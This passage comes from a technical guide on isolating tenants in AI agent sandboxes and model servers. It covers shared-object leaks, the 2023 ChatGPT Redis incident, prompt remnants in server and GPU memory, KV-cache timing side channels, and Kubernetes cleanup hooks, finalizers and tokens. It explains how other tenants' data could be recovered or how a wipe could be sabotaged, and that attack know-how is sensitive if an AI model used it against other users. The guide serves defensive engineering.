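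The advisory contradicts itself on whether a shared server object can send final results to the wrong client. It first calls such a server safe if its tools only return results, but elsewhere says that the server picks its transport when it begins to handle a request. If tenant A's request arrives after tenant B has connected, A's result goes to B's transport and A's client times out. The second account is more detailed, and an operator would be unwise to rely on the first.

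The advisory lists concurrent clients as a condition of both faults. Tenant A's session can still be open when the leak happens, and tenant B may receive the answer to a question that A asked a second ago. A cleanup step at the end of A's session would run too late to prevent this. Strictly, this isn't leftover state, but as in the other cases here, it happens because an object outlives the client it was made for.

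Version 1.26.0 adds three guards. A server object can no longer connect if it already has a transport, and a stateless transport can no longer handle more than one request. When a connection closes, the kit cancels the tools still running for it, and those tools check for cancellation before sending more messages. The first two guards turn a silent leak into an error but don't make sharing safe, so a service that shared these objects may stop working after the upgrade until its developers create a new server and transport for each request or session. Services that already did this were never affected.

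### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

A reused network connection caused a better-known leak three years earlier. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user information in Redis, an in-memory database, and reached it through a pool of shared connections. A server took a connection from the pool, sent a request, read the reply and put the connection back.

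The fault occurred when a request was cancelled after the server had sent it but before the server had read the reply. The connection went back to the pool with the reply still unread, and the next request to use that connection received the earlier user's data. Usually the data was of the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes the type matched and the server accepted another user's record as the right one.

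At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a spike in canceled requests. Some users then saw the titles of another active user's chats, and possibly the first message of a new one. The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of a credit card, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that the number of subscribers whose data was seen by someone else was "extremely low", because a subscriber had to open a particular email or account page during those hours to see it.

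The faulty code was in an open-source library, which OpenAI helped to patch. OpenAI also added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who asked for it. In any reused worker, such a check can catch a leftover record that the cleanup missed.

### Resetting a worker or replacing it

An operator who wants to reuse a worker safely has to reset it between tenants. A reset script would have to find everything that a session produces, from interpreter variables to browser logins. That includes some less obvious items:

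- settings stored inside loaded modules
- timers and scheduled jobs
- open database logins, and replies that nobody has read
- hidden files, and files in /dev/shm
- shell startup files that would run again in B's session
- open browser tabs, downloads and saved login files
- caches and lookup tables in the operator's own code.

If the script misses any of these, nothing reports the gap. The script still finishes successfully, and B's agent works normally because an extra file rarely breaks anything. Playwright's documentation gives a similar reason for not relying on cleaning a browser between software tests: people forget to do it, and some things, such as the record of visited links, are impossible to clean.

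Replacing the sandbox tends to fail visibly. If the operator forgets to include a needed package in the new one, B's agent stops with an error and someone fixes the image.

A reset can also fail if the script runs inside the sandbox, because A's agent may have had permission to change the programs the script depends on. A malicious tenant could replace the delete command with one that does nothing and reports success.

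Replacing part of a worker clears only the state held in that part. The table is for a case where A's agent left a variable in Python, a separate web server running in the background, a token in /tmp and a browser profile on disk, with no volumes attached.

| What the operator does before B arrives | Python variable | Background server | Token in /tmp | Browser cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs `%reset` | Gone | Still there | Still there | Still there |
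| Restarts only the Python process | Gone | Usually still there | Still there | Still there |
| Opens a new browser context | Still there | Still there | Still there | Hidden from the new context, but still on disk |
| Deletes the pod and starts a new one | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |

The argument for reusing workers is that it avoids the delay of a fresh start. AWS says a fresh start on Lambda takes from under 100 milliseconds to over a second. A sandbox with a browser and many packages may take longer. Kubernetes warm pools can hide the delay without reuse, as long as used sandboxes never go back into the pool.

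An operator can also keep workers running but reserve each one for a single tenant. AWS added this to Lambda in November 2025 as tenant isolation mode (AWS, 2025). The operator sends a tenant identifier with every call, and AWS reuses an environment only for calls with the same identifier. Before that, according to AWS, developers either wrote their own bug-prone separation logic inside the function or maintained a copy of the function for every tenant.

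AWS's *Tenant isolation* warns that reserving workers for individual tenants leads to more cold starts and an extra charge for each new environment. The tenant isolation mode doesn't work with two Lambda features that shorten the startup delay, and an operator can't turn it on for an existing function.

The protection depends on the identifier being correct, as it does with the session IDs that AWS uses for agents. A customer who can alter the identifier in a request can enter another tenant's environment, so AWS recommends that the application validate it. If the identifier stands for a whole company, employees of that company still share variables and files. By default, all tenants' calls also run with the same AWS permissions, so B's code may be able to read A's files in shared storage even though the two never share a worker.

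## Can prompts be recovered from a model server's memory or a GPU after a session?

Prompts can stay in a model server's memory long after their sessions end, and researchers have recovered them with a debugger. Ordinary tenants can only send requests to the server, so they cannot use a debugger on it. Flaws in the server's code are a bigger risk to tenants, and one such flaw let a client restore another client's saved conversation in all 200 trials. Researchers have also read data that other programs left on GPUs, though manufacturers have since changed many of the affected products.

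### One process for every tenant

An agent usually sends its prompts over the network to a model server outside its sandbox, a program such as vLLM or llama.cpp that keeps a language model loaded and answers requests. Suppose tenant A's agent puts fifty rows of the customer table into a prompt. When the operator deletes A's pod, the sandbox's copy of those rows is deleted too, but the model server runs in a different pod and keeps any copies it made.

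Operators can start a new sandbox for every session, but they can rarely start a new model server, because loading a model takes time and ties up expensive hardware. A server also works faster when it processes several tenants' requests together. One long-lived process therefore handles every tenant's prompts.

*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model server divides its work. The ordinary processor (CPU) schedules requests and moves data, while the GPU, which does many calculations in parallel, runs the model and holds most of the data computed from prompts. Only the server's own code keeps one user's data separate from another's, and that code changes often. The developers of vLLM, one such server, made about 7,500 changes in a year.

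A GPU's global memory is its large main memory, which all of its compute units can use. On a separate graphics card, it consists of the card's own memory chips. Local memory is a small, fast scratch area inside each compute unit, typically 16 to 64 KB. (NVIDIA calls it shared memory.)

For every token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt, the model computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses again for each later token. The server stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, usually in global memory, so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

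The GPU's driver allocates GPU memory, so Linux doesn't zero it as it does ordinary memory. Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani pointed out in *CUDA Leaks* (2013) that once a program copies data to an NVIDIA GPU, the driver takes over access control from the operating system.

### Prompts left in the server's ordinary memory

Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested llama.cpp's server with four open-weight models: Nemotron-3-Nano, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. They also tested LM Studio and Ollama, two applications for running models on a personal computer. Their machine had 16 GB of memory and a GPU with 8 GB, far less than a commercial service would use.

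For each request, the researchers generated a random identifier as a canary, checked that it wasn't already where they planned to search, and put it in the prompt. After the server answered, they used the debugger gdb to copy the process's memory and searched the copy for the identifier. An accidental match was practically impossible, so every match identified one request.

After the server finished answering, its memory still held 13 or 14 readable copies of each tenant's prompt. The researchers then ran sessions for twelve tenants in turn through the same process and took one snapshot at the end. They recovered 110 copies of prompt text, totalling about 10.8 MB, from 11 of the 12 tenants.

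A debugger trace showed that the server copies a prompt when it decodes the web request, when it inserts the text into the model's chat format and when it prepares the request for the model. If text outgrows its block of memory, the server moves it to a larger block and leaves the old copy behind. The server later frees these blocks, but the C library keeps many of them for the same process to reuse, and neither the library nor the kernel clears them.

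Ibrahim and colleagues then patched the server to overwrite the KV cache and selected request and response buffers after use. They repeated the twelve-tenant test:

| | Original server | Patched server |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tenants with recoverable prompts | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Readable copies | 110 | 78 |
| Recovered text | About 10.8 MB | About 3.35 MB |

The patch removed more than two-thirds of the text by volume but didn't fully protect any additional tenants. The 11 tenants still had about seven copies each on average, and an attacker needs only one. Clearing the KV cache had little effect on speed, changing the average request time by less than 0.6%, but the patch didn't cover every place where the server had put the text. An operator who writes a reset script for a reused sandbox faces the same difficulty.

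Moving part of the model to the GPU didn't remove the text from ordinary memory either. With Qwen3.5 partly on the GPU, there were nine canary hits after one request and 16 after two more. In a separate measurement, the nine hits were still there after the server sat idle for ten seconds. The CPU prepares the text even when the GPU does much of the computing. The test covered one model with partial offloading, so a server that runs the whole model on the GPU could behave differently.

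After stopping the server, the researchers found no canaries in the memory regions that had belonged to it. The physical memory may still have held data, but Linux would zero those pages before giving them to another process. Restarting the server would therefore protect later tenants from this leftover data, though the model would have to be reloaded.

A restart doesn't remove prompts that the software has written to disk. By default, LM Studio saved them in a plain-text log, where canaries remained readable days later. After turning off the `logSensitiveData` setting, the researchers found no canaries in the files they checked. They found no saved prompts in the Ollama files they examined.

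### Who can read the server's memory?

The memory tests assumed an attacker whose program runs on the same machine and under the same user account as the server. On a personal computer, a browser extension or an editor plug-in might meet that condition. In a typical agent service, B's agent runs in its own pod and can only send requests to the model server. It can't see the processes in the server's pod or attach a debugger to them.

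An operator can weaken this separation by running the agent and the model server in the same container, or in one pod whose containers share a process list. A node administrator can read the server's memory either way, and a core dump can save it to disk. The study therefore shows how much an intruder or a careless setup could expose, but it does not show that one customer of a normal service can read another's prompts.

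A bug in the server can also give a remote client more access than the operator intended. Ibrahim and colleagues cite CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in Ollama that makes it read past the end of a buffer. Leftover prompts make such a bug more dangerous because the memory past the buffer may contain other people's text.

Shi and colleagues demonstrated a more serious case with CVE-2025-24357, a flaw in vLLM before version 0.8.0 that let an attacker run code inside the server. They made the server use the first request's KV cache for every request. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, each introduced themselves, both received a reply that greeted Alice. The model used Alice's data to write Bob's reply, so he didn't need access to the server's memory.

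The proposed defence, GIFT, encrypts each user's data with a separate key. The main server handles only encrypted data, and a small trusted program decrypts it just before it goes to the GPU. That program also tracks which user owns each region of GPU memory and blocks operations that would mix different users' regions. A snapshot of the main server's memory would then contain no readable prompts.

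GIFT reduced the number of requests a fully loaded server could handle by at most 5%. A version that also protects data from the machine's operator reduced it by up to 10.7%. The design requires the client to convert text into tokens and encrypt it before sending it, so an operator would have to change the client software as well as the server.

### A saved conversation that any client could restore

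Ibrahim and colleagues also found a leak in llama.cpp that could be exploited without a debugger. The server has an option to save a conversation's state and restore it later. It checked that a client had a valid access key, but not that the saved conversation belonged to that client.

In each trial, tenant A saved a conversation containing a secret identifier, and tenant B, using a different valid key, asked the server to restore it. This worked in all 200 trials, 50 with each model. When the model then continued the restored conversation, it repeated A's secret in 126 of the 200 trials. Gemma and Qwen did so every time, Nemotron in half the trials and Phi-4 only once. These rates differed because the models continued the text differently, since the server had given B access to A's conversation every time.

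An ordinary tenant could exploit this flaw if the operator had turned on saving and let tenants reach that part of the server directly. In many agent services, tenants' requests pass through the operator's own code, which can refuse requests to save or restore conversations. An operator who needs this feature should have that code record which tenant owns each saved conversation and check the record before restoring it.

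Restarting the server doesn't fix this, because the saved conversations are files. The researchers reported the flaw to llama.cpp's maintainers.

### When tenants share a KV cache

A server may keep the KV cache from one request to speed up another. Two prompts that begin with the same text have the same keys and values for that part, so the server can skip the calculation the second time.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how servers find a match. They divide the prompt into blocks of tokens and use a function H to compute a short fingerprint, h, for each block:

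h₀ = H(block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

Each fingerprint after the first depends on the one before it, so a block matches only if all the earlier text matches too. The formula includes nothing that identifies the tenant, so B's request can use blocks that the server computed for A.

This reuse doesn't give B any of A's text, since B gets a match only by sending the same text. But the reply starts sooner when there is a match, so B can test a guess about what someone else has sent. In tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, the first token took an average of 20 to 318 milliseconds, depending on the model, when the beginning of the prompt was in the cache, and 786 to 2,998 milliseconds when it wasn't. For each model, the two sets of times didn't overlap, even over an internet connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds.

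An operator can close this timing side channel between customers by adding a different secret value, called a salt, to each account's fingerprints. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) notes that salting prevents reuse across tenants and doesn't separate people who share an account.

Giving each user a separate cache delays the first token of a response, and the delay depends on the model and on how much text the prompts share. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the first token arrived 2.3–8.9% later with Llama-2-13B and 8.3–38.9% later with the larger Llama-2-70B.

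### GPU memory after a program ends

A tenant whose agent runs its own GPU code, for example to train a small model, can look for leftover data more directly. In 2013, Di Pietro and colleagues tested two NVIDIA cards, a Tesla C2050 and a GeForce GT 640, using standard programming commands. One process wrote known values to global memory and ended. A second process then requested the same amount of memory and received all the values. When it requested a different amount, it received only some of them.

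Local memory leaked only while the first process was still running, because NVIDIA's software cleared it before the process exited. The researchers also tried to recover data from a program that was repeatedly encrypting a text. They obtained the text or part of the key in about 30% of attempts on the GeForce card and 12% on the Tesla.

NVIDIA's software has changed since then. While studying a different kind of attack on an RTX A6000, Lin, Yan and colleagues (*GPUBreach*, 2026) observed that the software zeroed freed regions of GPU memory.

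A discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, *16GB cudaMalloc() on A10 (24GB) takes ~300-400ms after previous cudaFree*, also suggests that NVIDIA's software clears memory. A user found that requesting 16 GB of GPU memory normally took 20–30 milliseconds, but took 300–400 milliseconds if the program had just freed the same amount. Another participant believed that newer versions of the software overwrite freed memory before it can be reused. A former NVIDIA employee recalled that the software already did this by 2014, and criticised the company for leaving such information deep in a slide deck.

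The delay disappeared when the user's program kept freed memory in its own pool. The user assumed that this avoided the scrubbing. If so, scrubbing, like Linux's zeroing of ordinary memory, doesn't protect tenants who share a model server.

This evidence makes the 2013 leak unlikely on a current NVIDIA card, but it is weaker than a written guarantee covering every card and driver. Clearing can also fail. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-0089* (2024) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's Windows driver that could disclose information from a previous client or another process, though the flaw wouldn't affect a Linux node.

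AMD's Linux drivers had a similar problem with global memory. In *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, first published in February 2025, AMD warned that a malicious process could read values left by another process on the same GPU. Linux 6.10 includes a fix. AMD doesn't believe the flaw affects products using ROCm, its software for general computing on GPUs, so AI servers built on ROCm should be safe from it.

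### LeftoverLocals

In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) showed that several manufacturers' GPUs failed to clear local memory between programs. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a listening program could read about 5.5 MB after each GPU call, which is the card's entire local memory (84 compute units with 64 KB each). Over the 33 layers of a model with 7 billion parameters, this added up to about 181 MB per query, enough to reconstruct most of the model's answer.

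The listener had to run on the same GPU at the same time as the victim, and it read what the victim's last calculation had left there. It could not have recovered an old session an hour later. The demonstration also required the victim to use a publicly available model, and the researchers had replaced one of llama.cpp's calculations with a version that made the attack simpler. Containers offered no protection because the data leaked through the GPU they shared.

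The researchers tested 11 devices and contacted seven manufacturers. The table combines the position they reported in early 2024 with AMD's later updates.

| Manufacturer | Affected? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Optional clearing mode, available from May 2024 |
| Apple | Yes | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; a MacBook Air with an M2 chip was still affected in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware update for some devices |
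| Imagination | Yes, according to Google | Fixed in a driver release of December 2023 |
| NVIDIA | No, according to NVIDIA | None needed |
| Arm | No, according to Arm | None needed |
| Intel | Not seen in the researchers' tests | No reply |

AMD matters most here because it also makes data-centre GPUs. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, a security bulletin last revised in July 2025, describes a mode that stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears data between them. For GPUs used without virtual machines, or shared within a single virtual machine, the bulletin lists ROCm 6.2.4 as the fix for the MI300A and MI300X, and ROCm 6.3.1 for the MI210 and MI250. Even after the update, the mode is off until an administrator enables it. AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that would otherwise run several processes at once.

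The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* explains that processes take turns on the GPU and that a small program, called a cleaner shader, clears local memory and registers between jobs. If processes didn't take turns, a listener could run after the victim's job but before the cleaning, as Sorensen and Khlaaf had warned about an earlier AMD driver. An administrator can also run the cleaner by hand when a user has finished, which would help when two pods use the GPU one after the other, but not when they share it.

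### How Kubernetes passes a GPU to the next pod

Kubernetes doesn't clear a GPU itself. It relies on a device plugin, a program usually supplied by the hardware manufacturer, to make the GPU available to containers. *KEP-3573*, the design document for these plugins, includes scrubbing and secure sharing among their purposes because each type of device works differently.

Kubernetes' *Device Plugins* describes an optional call, PreStartContainer, that lets a plugin reset a device before a container starts. The reset would happen just before B's container starts, not when A's ends. An operator has to check whether the plugin uses this call and what the reset clears.

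The simplest arrangement gives a whole GPU to one pod at a time. B's pod can't run alongside A's on that GPU, which rules out an attack like LeftoverLocals between them. When A's pod ends, its processes end and the driver frees their memory. A's data is then protected only if the driver clears that memory before B can use it.

With time-slicing, several pods take turns on one GPU. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that there is no memory or fault isolation between them, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives a similar warning. Each process on an NVIDIA GPU normally has its own memory addresses, as Lin and colleagues explain, so one pod can't simply open another's memory. But the GPU's memory isn't partitioned in hardware, and the driver has to keep the pods' data apart while both are active. Time-slicing is therefore better suited to pods from the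 same tenant than to pods from different tenants.

Some NVIDIA GPUs also support Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides the hardware into partitions. According to NVIDIA, each partition has its own path through the memory system, including separate cache banks and memory controllers. This separates simultaneous tenants much more strongly than time-slicing does. MIG alone doesn't erase a pod's data when the pod ends, so the data must still be cleared to keep it from the next pod that receives the same partition.

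MIG also doesn't hide all activity. *PAGE404* (2026) found a side channel between partitions on systems where the GPU and CPU share memory closely, such as NVIDIA's Grace Hopper. An observer in one partition could identify the type of work in another with about 90% accuracy or better, and could estimate how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of about five. The observer didn't read any prompts.

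| How pods use the GPU | Can two tenants use it at once? | What protects the next pod from leftovers? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU for one pod | No | Clearing by the driver or plugin |
| Time-slicing | Yes, in turns | Clearing by the driver, including while other pods are active |
| MIG partitions | Yes, in separate partitions | Clearing by the driver or plugin when a partition changes hands |

All three arrangements separate pods, so they help when each tenant's pod has its own access to a GPU. They don't separate tenants who share a model server, because that server is a single pod however the operator divides the hardware. To separate those tenants on the GPU, the operator has to run a server for each of them or rely on the server's own code.

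## Which cleanup hooks run when a pod ends, and when do they not run?

A preStop hook is a command or web request that Kubernetes runs just before it stops a container. Operators can attach one to save work or delete files. They can also clean up from outside the container with a controller, a program that watches Kubernetes' records and acts when they change. A preStop hook is easier to write, but a container can end in several ways that skip it, and a tenant can cause some of them.

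### From deletion request to removal

An ordinary pod deletion goes as follows, according to Kubernetes:

1. The operator's code asks the API server, which holds the cluster's records, to delete the pod. The API server sets a deadline, by default 30 seconds away. This interval is the grace period.
2. The kubelet on the pod's node sees the deadline and begins the shutdown. Meanwhile, the control plane marks the pod as not ready, so that load balancers stop sending it ordinary traffic.
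3. If a container has a preStop hook, the kubelet runs it.
4. After the hook finishes, the container's main process receives a TERM signal, which asks it to stop. A program can catch this signal and do its own cleanup.
5. If any process is still running when the grace period ends, it receives a KILL signal, which it can't catch or delay.
6. The kubelet unmounts the pod's volumes and deletes its emptyDir directories, and the API server deletes the pod's record. Persistent volumes remain.

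The termination grace period starts counting down before the PreStop hook runs. In an example from Kubernetes' *Container Lifecycle Hooks*, the grace period is 60 seconds, the hook takes 55, and the container needs another 10 to stop. Kubernetes kills the container five seconds after the hook finishes, before it can stop normally.

A hook that runs a command runs it inside the container, so the tenant's agent could tamper with it, as it could with a reset script. An operator can avoid this by putting the cleanup in a sidecar, a helper container with its own image. Kubernetes sends TERM to sidecars only after the main containers have stopped, so an agent that is slow to stop can use up the time the sidecar needs for cleanup.

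### A wipe that runs out of time

Suppose tenant A's container has a hook that takes 25 seconds to upload results. When the agent's main process then receives TERM, it starts a script that needs 12 seconds to delete A's files. The default 30-second grace period includes the hook's running time, so the script has only five seconds. It empties /tmp and deletes part of the browser profile, but never reaches the workspace.

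| Where A's data is | When KILL arrives | After Kubernetes deletes the pod |
|---|---|---|
| /tmp, in the writable layer | Deleted | Gone |
| Browser profile, on an emptyDir volume | Partly deleted | Gone |
| Workspace, on a persistent volume | Untouched | Still there |

The script spent its five seconds on files that Kubernetes was about to remove anyway. It should have started with the workspace, the only one of the three that outlasts the pod.

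Moving the wipe into the hook would help only slightly, because the kubelet allows a single two-second extension if a hook is still running when the grace period ends. The upload and wipe together need 37 seconds and would get 32. The operator can instead raise the pod's `terminationGracePeriodSeconds` to 60, but a large session could still exceed the limit because more files take longer to upload.

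An operator may not notice that a wipe was cut short. Kubernetes reports a failed hook as a FailedPreStopHook event but doesn't include the hook's logs. In this example the hook succeeded, so Kubernetes wouldn't report that event. Kubernetes also doesn't retry a hook's HTTP request if the receiver is down. In rare cases it runs a hook twice, so the wipe has to work on a directory that is already partly empty.

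### Endings that skip the hook

The `preStop` hook doesn't run when a container's main process exits or crashes on its own. Kubernetes calls the hook when it stops a container, and the call fails if the container has already ended. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the hook also doesn't run when a pod completes normally. After the process exits, the default restart policy, Always, has the kubelet start a new container in the same pod with the same volumes, even if the old one exited successfully. Under Never, the pod finishes, but its record stays until a person or controller deletes it.

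**The kernel kills the container for using too much memory.** No cleanup can run in the container first. The kubelet can then restart it in the same pod with the same volumes. An agent could cause this by loading a very large file, either by accident or because a malicious tenant wants to avoid the wipe.

**The kubelet evicts the pod.** When a node runs short of memory or disk space, the kubelet removes pods to free some. Kubernetes' *Node-pressure Eviction* lists the default thresholds on Linux, which include having less than 100 MiB of memory or less than 10% of the main disk available. At these "hard" thresholds, the kubelet ignores the pod's own grace period and kills it immediately. Administrators can also set "soft" thresholds, but the kubelet still kills pods immediately unless the administrator specifies a maximum grace period. Eviction deletes the pod's emptyDir files but not its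 persistent volumes.

**The node fails.** A node that loses power can't run a hook. In a planned shutdown, the kubelet can delay the shutdown and stop pods normally, but this feature is off by default because its two time settings are zero, according to Kubernetes' *Node Shutdowns*. A's emptyDir files remain on the failed node's disk. If the node comes back, the kubelet deletes the pods that were waiting for removal. Otherwise, some pods can stay "Terminating" forever.

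An administrator can mark a dead node as out of service, which makes Kubernetes forcibly delete the node's pods and detach their volumes. This lets another node use the volumes but does not erase their data.

When someone force-deletes a pod using `--force` and a grace period of zero, the API server removes the pod's record without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that the processes have stopped. The kubelet still gives the processes a short time before killing them, but if the kubelet can't be reached, they may run indefinitely. Meanwhile, Kubernetes accepts a new pod with the same name. If the operator's code names directories on a network share after pods, tenant B's new pod could be using a directory that tenant A's agent is still writing to.

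The table also includes two cases in which the pod survives. In one, a health check fails and the kubelet restarts the container. In the other, a newer feature restarts all of the pod's containers in place.

| What happens | Does the preStop hook run? | Files on an emptyDir volume | Files on a persistent volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | Yes, within the grace period | Gone | Still there unless the hook deletes them |
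| Failed health check | Yes | Still there unless the hook deletes them | Still there unless the hook deletes them |
| Main process exits or crashes, then restarts | No | Still there | Still there |
| Out-of-memory kill, then restart | No | Still there | Still there |
| In-place restart of all containers | No | Still there | Still there |
| Hard eviction | No time to finish | Gone | Still there |
| Node loses power | No | On that node's disk | Still there, if stored off the node |
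| Forced deletion | Little or no time | Gone once the kubelet cleans up | Still there |

### Cleanup from outside the container

#### Finalizers

A finalizer is a key on an object's record that makes Kubernetes wait for cleanup before deleting the record. Suppose each tenant's workspace is a directory on a shared network drive, and the operator puts the finalizer `example.com/wipe-workspace` on every tenant's volume claim. Deletion follows the process in Kubernetes' *Finalizers*. When someone deletes tenant A's claim, the API server adds a deletion time but keeps the record. The operator's controller detects the change, empties A's directory and removes the key. Kubernetes then deletes the claim.

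The key contains no code, so the operator has to write and run the controller. The wipe works no matter how A's pod ended and can take longer than 30 seconds. If the controller breaks, the claim stays in the "Terminating" state, where the operator can see it.

When a claim is stuck in deletion, an administrator may be tempted to remove its finalizer by hand. Kubernetes then completes the deletion, but A's files remain on the drive with no claim to show that they are there. The documentation advises against removing a finalizer this way unless the administrator understands its purpose and has done the cleanup by other means. The operator also has to add the finalizer before deletion is requested, because Kubernetes doesn't allow new ones afterward.

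#### Owner references

An owner reference marks one Kubernetes object as belonging to another. If the Secret that holds A's passwords lists A's pod as its owner, Kubernetes' garbage collector deletes the Secret after the pod is gone.

Kubernetes' *Ephemeral Volumes* describes a volume type for which Kubernetes creates a new storage claim for each pod, makes the pod the claim's owner and deletes the claim with the pod. The claim's name combines the pod's name and the volume's name, so a later pod could need the same name while the old claim still exists. Kubernetes checks the owner and refuses to use the old claim for the new pod. The new pod can't start until the conflict is resolved, but the old pod's data doesn't leak to it.

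The claim lasts as long as the pod's record, so a finished pod holds its storage until it is deleted. A reclaim policy of Retain leaves the volume behind even after the claim is gone. One deletion option also leaves the pod's dependents in place.

Owner references across namespaces also cause problems, according to the Kubernetes documentation. Persistent volumes don't belong to any namespace, so if an operator names a pod as a volume's owner, the garbage collector can't collect the volume. If a claim names an owner in a different namespace, Kubernetes treats the owner as missing and may delete the claim while a session is using it. Kubernetes reports both mistakes as OwnerRefInvalidNamespace events.

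#### Expiry times

An expiry time ends sessions that nobody closes. With the pod setting `activeDeadlineSeconds`, Kubernetes stops a pod after a set time and marks it as failed, but doesn't delete it. For a Job, a Kubernetes object that runs pods until they finish a task, the setting `ttlSecondsAfterFinished` deletes the Job and its pods a set time after the Job finishes. An operator who runs each session as a Job needs both settings, because `ttlSecondsAfterFinished` has no effect while the agent keeps running. In Agent Sandbox, the `shutdownPolicy` setting controls what happens when a sandbox expires.

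#### The storage driver

When Kubernetes deletes a volume under the Delete policy, a storage driver has to delete the disk behind it. This used to fail if someone deleted the volume's record before the claim. Kubernetes then ignored the policy, and the disk stayed in the storage system with no record of it in the cluster. Kubernetes' *Prevent PersistentVolume Leaks When Deleting out of Order graduates to GA* (2025) announced a fix in version 1.33. ("Leak" in the title means storage that is never released; no other tenant has to read it.)

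The fix puts a finalizer on each volume and removes it only after the storage system has deleted the disk. For most current drivers, the fix also requires version 5.0.1 or later of the external-provisioner helper program. It doesn't cover volumes that an administrator set up by hand with Kubernetes' older, built-in drivers.

Upgrading doesn't reveal disks that had already lost their records. To find them, an operator of an older cluster would have to compare the storage provider's list of disks with the cluster's list of volumes. Tenant B can't read an orphaned disk unless someone attaches it to B's pod, but tenant A's data stays on the disk, perhaps long after the operator told A that the data had been deleted.

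### Starting the next session clean

All these methods are meant to remove A's data when A's session or storage ends. An operator can also protect B by starting B's session in a new pod, from a fixed image and with new volumes. A's code has no part in preparing the new pod, so Kubernetes builds it the same way whether A's agent exited normally, crashed or sabotaged the wipe.

This protection requires that the image is fixed and that the new pod doesn't mount a volume or cache that A's agent could write to. An image tag such as `latest` can refer to different contents over time, but a digest, which is a fingerprint of the contents, always identifies the same image.

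The operator can check the workspace before B's agent starts by using an init container, which runs before a pod's main containers. Under the Never restart policy, the pod fails if the init container fails, so an init container that fails when it finds unexpected files would give B an error instead of A's report. The check is useful even with new volumes because some storage drivers can put initial data on them.

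A clean start doesn't erase A's data, which may remain on a retained volume or in a log. The operator may have promised A that it would delete the data, and a later mistake could expose it. But if the deletion fails, the operator can retry the next day without putting B at risk in the meantime.

### Credentials that outlast their files

Deleting a file that contains a credential doesn't revoke the credential, so a logged copy of A's cloud token still works until the token expires or someone revokes it.

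Kubernetes ties its own tokens more closely to the pod. By default, each pod receives a token for the API server that identifies the pod's service account, the identity its processes use. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-1205*, a token bound to an object is valid only while that object exists. The token includes the pod's unique ID, so a token from A's deleted pod doesn't work even if a new pod has the same name.

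A finalizer can keep a pod's record in place after a deletion request, but it doesn't keep the pod's service account token valid for long. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* says that the API server rejects the token 60 seconds after the deletion deadline, which is 90 seconds after the request with the default 30-second grace period.

A service outside the cluster can check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the API server. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* warns that such a service will accept the token until it expires, even if the pod no longer exists. To find out whether the pod still exists, the service has to send the token to the API server for review.

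A token may also expire later than an operator expects. The documentation gives the default lifespan as one hour, but its sample token is valid for 365 days. This may be because KEP-1205 allowed tokens to last many years while clusters moved away from an older kind of token. An operator can check a token's lifespan by decoding it and comparing its issue time (`iat`) with its expiry time (`exp`).

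Revoking A's token doesn't help if B's pod uses the same service account. Kubernetes assigns every pod in a namespace the `default` service account unless the operator specifies another. Suppose A's agent saves a password in an external secrets store that organizes its contents by service account. B's agent gets a new token for the same account, so it can read A's password from the store.

The CNCF (Cloud Native Computing Foundation), which hosts Kubernetes, warned in its 2026 guidance on agents that reusing an identity across agents or sessions "can result in agents retaining or leaking state". It recommends giving each running agent a unique identity, with credentials that expire when the agent shuts down or its session times out, and binding those credentials to the pod's unique ID where possible. The guidance doesn't cite an incident, but the secrets-store example shows how one could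 happen. A separate service account for each tenant would be enough to prevent it. A separate account for each session, as the CNCF recommends, would also keep one tenant's sessions apart.

### An example pod specification

This specification is for a single-use sandbox. The names, paths and times are examples, and the operator would have to write the two programs in /opt.

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
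kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: session-7f3a9c               # random; never reused
  namespace: tenant-a
spec:
  restartPolicy: Never               # a crash ends the sandbox
  activeDeadlineSeconds: 28800       # stop after 8 hours
  terminationGracePeriodSeconds: 60  # time to upload and stop
  serviceAccountName: session-7f3a9c # one identity per session
  automountServiceAccountToken: false  # no default API token
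  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 1000
    fsGroup: 1000                    # lets the agent write to volumes
  initContainers:
  - name: check-workspace
    image: registry.example.com/agent@sha256:<digest>
    command: ["/opt/check-empty", "/workspace"]  # fail if files exist
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: workspace, mountPath: /workspace}
  containers:
  - name: agent
    image: registry.example.com/agent@sha256:<digest>  # exact image
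    lifecycle:
      preStop:
        exec:
          command: ["/opt/upload-results"]  # saves work; wipes nothing
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: tmp, mountPath: /tmp}
    - {name: workspace, mountPath: /workspace}
    - {name: token, mountPath: /var/run/secrets/tokens, readOnly: true}
  volumes:
  - name: tmp
    emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 1Gi}       # deleted with the pod
  - name: workspace
    ephemeral:                       # new claim, owned by this pod
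      volumeClaimTemplate:
        spec:
          accessModes: ["ReadWriteOncePod"]
          storageClassName: session-delete  # reclaim policy: Delete
          resources:
            requests: {storage: 10Gi}
  - name: token
    projected:
      sources:
      - serviceAccountToken:
          path: token
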